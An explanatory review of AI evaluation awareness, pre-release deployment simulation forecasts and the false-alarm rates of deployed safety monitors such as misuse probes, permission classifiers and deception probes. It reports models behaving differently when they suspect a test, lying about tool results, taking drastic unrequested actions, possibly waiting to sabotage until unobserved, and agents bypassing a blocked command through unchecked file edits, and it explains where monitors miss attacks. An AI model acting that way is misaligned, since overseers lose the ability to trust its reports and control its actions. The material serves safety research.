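Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test cases as tests, the measured rate is 0.11%. If it mistakes 5% of live conversations for tests, its live rate is 0.96%, almost nine times higher, even if the test and live prompts contain the same requests. Reweighting the test cases to match live use helps little, because the 1% that the model took to be real would need 95% of the weight, and the developer usually can't tell which cases they are.

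The error can also be in the opposite direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got higher safety scores. But a model may be most likely to suspect a test when a request is blatantly harmful, and it might refuse that request anyway.

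Experiments that alter the model's reasoning are better evidence, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two with different results. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In the other, which used open-weight reasoning models, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers. The effect may well depend on the model and the behaviour.

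*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test. Telling a model that it is in real use doesn't solve this problem. When researchers tried it in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models still gave a probability of 15% to 55% that they were in an evaluation.

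### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is meant to avoid unrepresentative prompts and tests that the model can recognise. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader (another language model with fixed instructions) counts each known kind. After the release, OpenAI runs the same grader on live conversations to check the simulation's forecasts.

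| Baseline | Conversations | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts | Chosen for past failures | New |
| Previous model's live rate | Recent use | Old |
| Deployment Simulation | Recent use | New |

The developer wants to know how the new model will behave in future conversations. The simulation uses the new model, but still assumes that people will use it much as they used the last one.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others concern misleading the user, such as by lying about a tool's results.

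The main test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results used to check them. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they ran the simulation only in retrospect.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The first test was whether the simulation could predict the direction of change. Among cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for difficult prompts on harmful content.

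The 13 cases, listed in the appendix of Williams and colleagues, come from three launches. Three of the six misses for difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed on any extremism prompt, so the test showed no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts were right seven times. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. For GPT-5.4, the only launch with blind forecasts, both methods were right in 7 of 9 categories. The simulation is probably better at predicting direction, but the evidence is weaker than the gap between 92% and 54% suggests.

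A developer also needs to know how large the rates will be. The table shows rates for five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished a task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
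| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts were off by a median factor of about 1.5. Using GPT-5.2's misbehavior rates to predict GPT-5.4's would have given about the same median error. The largest error would have been a factor of about 5, compared with 21 for the simulation.

The researchers predicted that the simulation would beat the previous model's rate overall, but it did not. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score depends on how probable the live counts would be if the forecast were correct, and common behaviours can affect it most. The simulation gained a lot on lying about tools and lost about as much on fabricated facts. Without the fabricated facts category, it would have had the better average.

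An earlier version of this comparison was more favourable to the simulation, partly because the researchers had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They corrected the error after seeing the results, even though doing so made their method look worse.

The simulation was closer than the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison somewhat favours the simulation, because using the previous model's rate means forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly in categories selected for having changed. A developer also can't know before release which categories those will be. Still, the previous model's rate can never reveal a large increase in misbehaviour, which is what a developer most needs to discover in time.

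To predict live rates from difficult prompts, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. GPT-5.4 didn't fail on any difficult prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line predicted a live rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The true rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0. The simulation's predictions were better than those from difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the fitted lines after seeing the live results.

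### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had already had with it. Because these conversations matched live use, any remaining gap between simulated and live rates had to come from the simulation itself or from chance. They separately measured the effect of changes in users' conversations by comparing this run with one on GPT-5.2's conversations.

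The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. If it had reproduced live conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was generating responses with different software from the live service, which they have since changed. The conversations were realistic, but the model answered them under unrealistic conditions, which is the same kind of mistake as recording a pump in a quiet hall.

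Rates also varied while the same model was in use. In the typical category, they varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during these periods. The "previous model's rate" therefore depends on which weeks the developer measures. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods, but now think that sampling the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

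OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a later version of the method, which compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. If the simulation halves both models' rates, the ratio between them is still correct. For GPT-5.5, simulated and live rates differed by a median factor of 1.2, so the simulation seems to have improved. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against live results. A developer that wants to learn from its forecasts has to keep the old version of the simulation running long enough to score them.

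### Whether replayed conversations look like tests

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model whether each conversation came from a test or from real use, searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and searched that reasoning for any thoughts about how people might be checking its work.

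| Source | Labelled a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Thinks about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

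On all three measures, replayed conversations were far closer to live ones than were the tests for misaligned behaviour, such as scheming (pursuing a hidden goal) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The copies of GPT-5.2 often recognised tests from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

The 26.80% is an average over 15 sets of tests. More than half of the cases came from one set about sabotaging safety research, in which the model mentioned a test 43.68% of the time. In eight other sets the model never mentioned a test, but the copies labelled at least 99% of those cases as tests when asked, so a model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it.

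*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's spontaneous mentions of being tested as a lower bound on its awareness of being tested. The model's ability to tell tests from real use when asked is probably closer to an upper bound, since it may not make that distinction unprompted while it works.

Models mentioned a test less often in replayed conversations than in live ones. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply suggests that models become suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens more often in real use. If so, the lower rate is a sign that the simulation still leaves out some of the problems that occur in real use.

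### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers can't read OpenAI's private logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations. They replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

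That is a good result for conversations from 2023 and 2024 with much older models. It is accurate enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones but not to certify a rate.

The companion post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports much larger errors in the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools. About two thirds of the conversations in its WildChat sample had at most two user messages, so the sample includes little of the long, tool-heavy work in which those problems arise.

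Outside researchers also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Without it, the average error on the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found the largest loss of accuracy in judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

### New users, rare failures and tools

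A replay includes only what past users did. If a new model can do something that earlier ones couldn't, people will use it for new kinds of work that don't appear in the old conversations. This violates the support condition, so reweighting the old conversations can't correct for it.

The conversations also came from only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, API requests, and conversations with attached files. They checked the forecasts against live conversations with the same exclusions, so the results provide little evidence about the excluded traffic.

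Severe failures may be too rare to appear in a replay. If one occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. A 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations, and even then the graders might miss the failure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit in these experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. Finding rarer failures still requires difficult prompts designed to provoke them.

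The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. The researchers assumed that it would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs in 3 of every 100,000 responses should appear about 21 times in 700,000, so it would very probably reach that threshold. The audit found nothing new in live conversations with GPT-5.4. In retrospect, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. That is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

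Tool use also makes replay difficult. An agent may read files, run programs and search the web hundreds of times in one task, and the files and websites may have changed by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' work with the company's coding agent.

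A judge model then tried to tell the simulated work from the real work. At first it mistook the simulation for real work 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model also had the original tool results, the code as it was at the time, a database of past results and read-only access to network services. But GPT-5.4 was both the imitator and the judge, and a different judge might notice differences that it missed.

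### Who can check the method

OpenAI developed the simulation, ran it, graded the responses and reported the accuracy. The researchers limited their own freedom by registering forecasts in advance, and they published results that went against them. But GPT-5 Thinking graded both the forecasts and the live responses. If it misses half the lies in both, the forecast can match the measured live rate exactly even though both are half the true rate. Human reviewers outside the company could check a sample of the grader's decisions, at least on public conversations.

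No outside group seems to have repeated the full comparison, which requires results from live use after release. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies one part of the method to another developer's model, comparing how often the model mentions a test in safety evaluations and in live use. The rates were similar except on jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The other tests therefore seem reasonably realistic, but this comparison doesn't test whether the developer can forecast misbehaviour.

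WildChat lets researchers compare models from different companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, but an OpenAI model judged the responses and may have favoured models trained under similar rules. The ranking hardly changed when they switched judges, though the second judge was also an OpenAI model.

### Making written tests more realistic

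Replay can't test situations that have not happened yet, such as a model with the chance to sabotage research on its own successor, so someone has to write those tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, try to separate two reasons why a model might recognise that it is being tested. The task may be rare in real use, or the surroundings may look artificial, with implausible files or tool results.

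Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute took real tasks that staff had given to the coding agent Claude Code and reran them in their simulated environment. They then asked three models to tell the simulated versions from the real ones. The best was right only 62% of the time and the other two did worse than chance, so the simulated environment was fairly convincing. But all three models could still tell the sabotage tests, which ran in the same environment, from the staff's real work with Claude Code. The models therefore probably recognized the tests by their tasks.

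Souly and colleagues argue that a model's suspicion during an evaluation matters less if the same task would also make it suspicious in real use, since it would then behave the same way in both. But nobody knows how a model would react to a real opportunity for sabotage until one arises. The researchers found no confirmed cases, but acknowledge that a model might wait to attempt sabotage until it was confident that nobody would catch it.

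Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make the tests themselves more realistic. Their auditor, a language model that plays the user and imitates the tools, drafts several versions of each message or tool result. The model under test criticises the drafts, and the auditor uses the most realistic one after revision. The researchers then showed the tested model a complete test beside a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. The table shows how often it chose the test. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the test 50% of the time.

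| Model | Ordinary test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The revised tests are more realistic, but all four models can still usually recognise them as tests. The revisions also raised scores for worrying behaviour on three models and lowered them on GPT-5.5.

These changes may not be due to lower evaluation awareness, because the revisions also changed the situations. Blunt harmful requests became subtler and more gradual, and Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5's high scores on the ordinary tests had come largely from drastic actions that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing, and the revised tests no longer included the circumstances that led to those actions. To measure the effect of awareness alone, researchers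 would have to keep the situation fixed and change only whether the model believed it was real.

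## Alarm thresholds on deployed AI systems

Developers also run monitors on deployed AI systems, and a few have published the monitors' false-alarm rates. To interpret such a rate, a reader has to know which cases the developer used to set the threshold and which it used to count false alarms. These two sets of cases may come from different populations, and the cases in live use may come from a third.

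### Misuse probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind wants to stop people from using its Gemini models for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with these attacks. The probes cost very little to run because they read activations that Gemini computes anyway, whereas checking every prompt with an equally capable language model could double the total cost. Detection is difficult because attackers and security staff ask similar questions.

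The researchers deliberately used different kinds of prompt at each stage.

| Stage | Harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Short prompts, including traffic from one Google product; security questions | Short; spread over several messages |
| Setting the threshold | Short prompts, including traffic from another product, none about coding | Short |
| Testing | Short coding prompts; very long coding prompts; security questions | Short; very long; spread over several messages; jailbreaks |

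The very long harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made them by adding whole public codebases before or after short coding requests from the test data. They left such prompts out of training because including them made training 22 times as expensive.

The threshold doesn't come from a nominal false-alarm rate. Kramár and colleagues choose the value that minimises a weighted average of error rates:

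weighted error = Σ (w × error rate) / Σ w

The weight w is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The weight of 2 had no effect on the threshold, because the data for setting it included no security questions. The rule therefore came down to

(50 × false-alarm rate + 5 × share of attacks missed) / 55

Suppose one threshold flags 0.2% of ordinary prompts and misses 15% of attacks, while a lower one flags 0.9% and misses 9%. Their weighted errors are 1.55% and 1.64%, so the rule selects the higher threshold. Under this rule, a lower threshold is worth using only if it catches at least ten more percentage points of attacks for each percentage point of false alarms it adds.

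Because the rule uses attacks, the resulting false-alarm rate depends partly on which attacks the researchers collected. It also depends on their choice of weights. They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the probes missed so many. For the probe they eventually selected, false alarms on short coding prompts were 0.21% with the old weights and 0.7% with the new ones, while missed short attacks fell from 16.7% to 8.6%. (The weights also determine which of 100 trained copies of a probe the researchers keep, so the threshold may not be the only difference.)

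### Why long prompts changed the scores

A probe computes a result for each token and then combines the results into one score for the prompt. The table compares several ways of combining them. Only the probe in the last row had long prompts in its training data.

| Probe | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
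| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Rolling average (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Averaging over all the tokens in a prompt dilutes the evidence of an attack. If ten tokens in a prompt of 900,000 reveal the harmful request, they contribute one part in 90,000 to the average. An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens it scores as relevant, but not enough to prevent dilution. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe flags too many long prompts, but in their main results it flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks.

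MultiMax has the opposite problem. It uses several scoring rules, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. Each extra token adds a chance of a high score, just as each extra check in an agent's task adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others. The chance of a false alarm is then 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000.

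The selected probe takes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages. This reduces the influence of a single odd token, while a harmful sentence still stands out. The probe flagged ten of the 812 long harmless prompts in the test (1.2%), about as many as the probe trained on long data, and it cost less to train. With only ten prompts flagged, the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 2.3%.

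A separate, higher threshold for long prompts might have fixed the 20-head MultiMax probe. That would work only if long attacks still scored higher than long harmless prompts, and we can't tell from the published error rates whether they did.

The selected probe also flagged 6.7% of short harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless security conversations of several messages. Someone who teaches network defence could therefore see about ten times as many false alarms as an ordinary programmer. Kramár and colleagues consider occasional false alarms on such requests acceptable, and so accept that the monitor will inconvenience these users more than others.

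The researchers also tested a system that combines the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It accepts prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Flash to classify. When Flash classified about 8% of prompts, the weighted error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. The researchers don't report a separate false-alarm rate for the combined system.

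Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, but they publish no false-alarm rate for live traffic. The short test prompts draw on real users' coding traffic, so 0.7% is probably a better guide to the live rate than a figure from curated prompts would be, though only for short coding requests. They report no rate for harmless prompts as long as 50,000 tokens, and a short request padded with public code may not resemble a real project.

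### Permission requests in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes one at a time. Nearly all of these requests were probably for harmless actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests.

Anthropic also tested how well people notice dangerous requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, or about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This is the loss of attention Axelsson predicted for security staff. But the testers weren't protecting their own projects, and those who had seen 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

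Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode replaces most of these requests with an automatic check. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no check. For most other actions, such as shell commands, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. In the first stage, it answers only yes or no, with an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it would block the action, it considers the same material again in a second stage, using step-by-step reasoning.

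The wording of each stage's instructions, rather than a numerical threshold, determines how cautious that stage is. Anthropic tuned the first stage on 52 real dangerous actions from its employees' sessions, so that it would miss fewer of them than the second stage does. Anthropic measured false alarms on different data, 10,000 tool calls (individual agent actions) from its employees' normal work. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the full system blocked 0.4%, so the second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms.

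The 0.4% is a rate per tool call, so a programmer is more likely to see a false alarm over a whole session. If a session has 100 harmless calls and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 33%. Anthropic argues that this is tolerable because the agent learns why the system blocked the action and normally finds another way. A human has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

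### The same system on ambiguous tasks

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks where the user's wishes are clear but the exact target or scope is not. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they covered and how much damage a mistake could do. A language model labelled each action safe or unsafe, using a fixed rule for which items the user had authorised the agent to touch.

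| Safe actions | Number | Blocked | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 69 | 22 | 31.9% |
| All, including file edits that skip the check | 111 | 22 | 19.8% |
| All, low-risk setting | 65 | 6 | 9.2% |
| All, high-risk setting | 46 | 16 | 34.8% |

More than half of the false alarms came from restarting services, where the system blocked 13 of 40 safe actions, or 32.5%. (The paper gives 29.5%, apparently because it divides by all 44 actions, including four unsafe ones.) When the system blocked a safe restart, the agent often tried again, and Ji and colleagues counted each new block as another false alarm, so some of the 22 false alarms are repeats. To allow for this, they resampled whole requests, which gives an interval of 21% to 49% for the high-risk setting. Each request also ran only once, with one model as the agent.

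### How 0.4% and 31.9% can both be right

The two rates come from different mixes of normal cases, as in the chat and coding example. Suppose the classifier blocks 31.9% of harmless calls that are as ambiguous as those in the test. An overall rate of 0.4% is then possible if such calls make up at most 0.4/31.9, or about one in 80, of the harmless calls by Anthropic's employees. That seems plausible, since programmers spend much more time running tests than cancelling jobs on a shared cluster. Ji and colleagues also attribute the gap to the workload rather than to a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

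A team that manages servers all day could see far more false alarms. If a fifth of its harmless calls resembled the test, at least 6.4% of all its harmless calls would be blocked. A false alarm might also have worse consequences for that team than a retry. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would reach the limit of 20 blocks after an average of 5,000 calls, compared with about 63 calls at 31.9%.

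Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a safe action. One test request mentions that a stale job "could use attention", and the researchers count cancelling that job as authorised. Anthropic instructs the classifier to be stricter, treating "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order, and anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. Some of the 22 blocks might be correct under those instructions, but the published results don't show how many because they don't list the false alarms request by request.

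The classifier's settings could also affect the false-alarm rate. By default, it trusts only the code repository the user is working in, but users can tell it which servers and storage belong to their organisation. Anthropic doesn't report which settings its employees used, or whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and edits that skip the classifier. In the ambiguous tasks, including file edits lowered the false-alarm rate from 31.9% to 19.8% without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

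Anthropic warned users in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might occasionally block harmless actions. That warning is fair for users whose work resembles that of Anthropic's employees, but someone who mostly restarts production services needs a false positive rate measured on that kind of work.

### When auto mode became the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. By November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The live population had grown to include people who were using auto mode only because they hadn't changed a setting.

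Anthropic had also changed the classifier, adding information about whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work, along with new rules about sharing data. Each of these changes could cause or prevent false alarms. Knowing that a repository is private might make the classifier accept a harmless upload, while a strict rule against sending secrets elsewhere might make it block a harmless test file containing a fake password.

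The August announcement gives no new false-alarm rate. The experiment with 1,053 testers can't provide one because it compared people to auto mode only on dangerous commands. The announcement reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included at least one block. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, so at most about 10% of sessions had a false alarm. A rate of 0.4% per call would produce that figure if every session had about 26 harmless calls and the calls were independent. But a lower rate with longer sessions would also produce it, so the figure neither confirms nor contradicts the original measurement.

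In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps, and noted that the data in the August announcement apply only to Claude Code. Using those apps for email or spreadsheets will produce actions that are unlikely to appear in a sample of programmers' tool calls.

### Probes for deception

Researchers have also built probes to detect when a language model is deceiving someone. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an influential example from 2025, in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained several probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tested the probes on situations unlike the training data, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. They compared deceptive responses with transcripts unrelated to deception,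 and also with honest responses.

The choice of baseline affects the alarm threshold, because unrelated transcripts may be much easier to recognise as harmless than honest reports about trades. A threshold set on unrelated chat answers may therefore flag many honest trading reports. An operator who monitors a trading agent will mostly see such reports, and should calibrate the threshold on them.

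*AgentDecept* (2026) applies probes to AI agents that use software tools under pressure. The researchers fed records of a Gemini agent's work into another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. They set thresholds using neutral turns, where a turn is a single step in the agent's work.

| Target | AUROC | Records caught, 1% of neutral turns flagged | Records caught, 2% of neutral turns flagged |
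|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% |
| Falsification, concealment or equivocation | 0.943 | not given | 35.9% |

Doubling the allowed false-alarm rate tripled the detection rate for falsification. Nearly two fifths of the falsified records must therefore score between the two thresholds, so a small shift in scores could greatly change how many the probe catches. Jailbreak detectors' detection rates were also sensitive to the threshold, despite a high AUROC.

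The false-alarm rate is per turn, but the detection rate is per record of a whole task. If each task has 20 independent turns, a reviewer would have to read about a third of all harmless tasks at the nominal 2% false-alarm rate. The actual rate per turn could exceed 2% if an agent that stays honest under pressure scores higher there than on neutral turns.

Specialised probes might separate deception from honest behaviour better. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and concluded that no single one works for all kinds of deception. Matching the training prompts to a particular kind of deception raised the AUROC by an average of 0.108 across ten data sets. On one of them it rose from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697.

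The improvement in AUROC doesn't establish the large reduction in the burden of false alarms that the researchers describe. Even at an AUROC of 0.697, a random honest case outscores a random deceptive one about 30% of the time. Running several specialised probes together also adds false alarms. With 16 probes, one for each kind of deception in the study, and a false-alarm rate of 1% each, the combined rate would be about 15% if the probes were independent.

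### When a threshold needs to be reset

A deployed monitor can become inaccurate when the monitored model, the monitor itself, the users or the tools change. Hospital sepsis alerts became far more frequent when the patients changed, although the threshold didn't. There is much less evidence for AI monitors. Neither Kramár and colleagues nor Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate for the same monitor before and after a model update, so the case for recalibration is based mainly on how the monitors work.

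| Change | Why the old threshold may fail |
|---|---|
| New monitored model | It may have different activations, write differently or take more actions per task |
| New version of the monitor | It may judge the same cases differently |
| New user group | The mix of requests changes, and some kinds may be entirely new |
| New tool or longer inputs | New kinds of action appear, and each case may give more chances for a false alarm |

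The Gemini probes depend directly on the monitored model. A probe is a set of weights for one model's activations, and a new model may represent the same idea with quite different activations. The developer should therefore retrain the probe and set a new threshold when the model changes, even if the users and their prompts stay the same. The method in *AgentDecept* partly avoids this dependence because its probe uses activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, which the developer can keep when the agent changes. But a new agent may write differently, which can change the scores, so the developer still needs to test the threshold.

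Auto mode's classifier is a separate language model from the agent, and either can change. An agent that works for longer will trigger more false alarms per session even if the rate per call is constant. At 0.4% per call, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% in a session with 25 harmless calls and 63% in one with 250. Anthropic presents longer unsupervised work as one of the benefits of auto mode, so sessions are likely to get longer.

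The tools available to agents can change which actions reach the classifier. When agents in the test by Ji and colleagues couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, they often edited the file that listed the jobs instead, and the classifier doesn't check such edits. If the operator installed the missing command, more harmless actions would reach the classifier and false alarms could increase, even though neither the users nor the classifier had changed.

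An operator can test a new version of a monitor with little review work by running it beside the old one on the same live cases, while only the old one blocks anything. Reviewers then need to read only the cases on which the two disagree. If the new version flags 30 calls that the old one allowed, and allows 10 that the old one flagged, they read 40 calls. If all 40 are harmless, the new version has raised 20 more false alarms than the old one. Apollo Research made a similar comparison for auto mode, using attacks. The revised classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Anthropic published no matching comparison for harmless actions.

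When the model, users or tools change but the monitor doesn't, the operator has no second version of the monitor to compare it with, but can repeat the pre-launch test on a fresh sample of harmless calls. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a sample of 2,000 calls should produce about eight false alarms. If the rate hasn't changed, 16 or more would occur less than 1% of the time, provided the calls are independent. Taking one call from each of 2,000 sessions helps keep them independent, although it gives calls from short sessions more weight than they have in live traffic.
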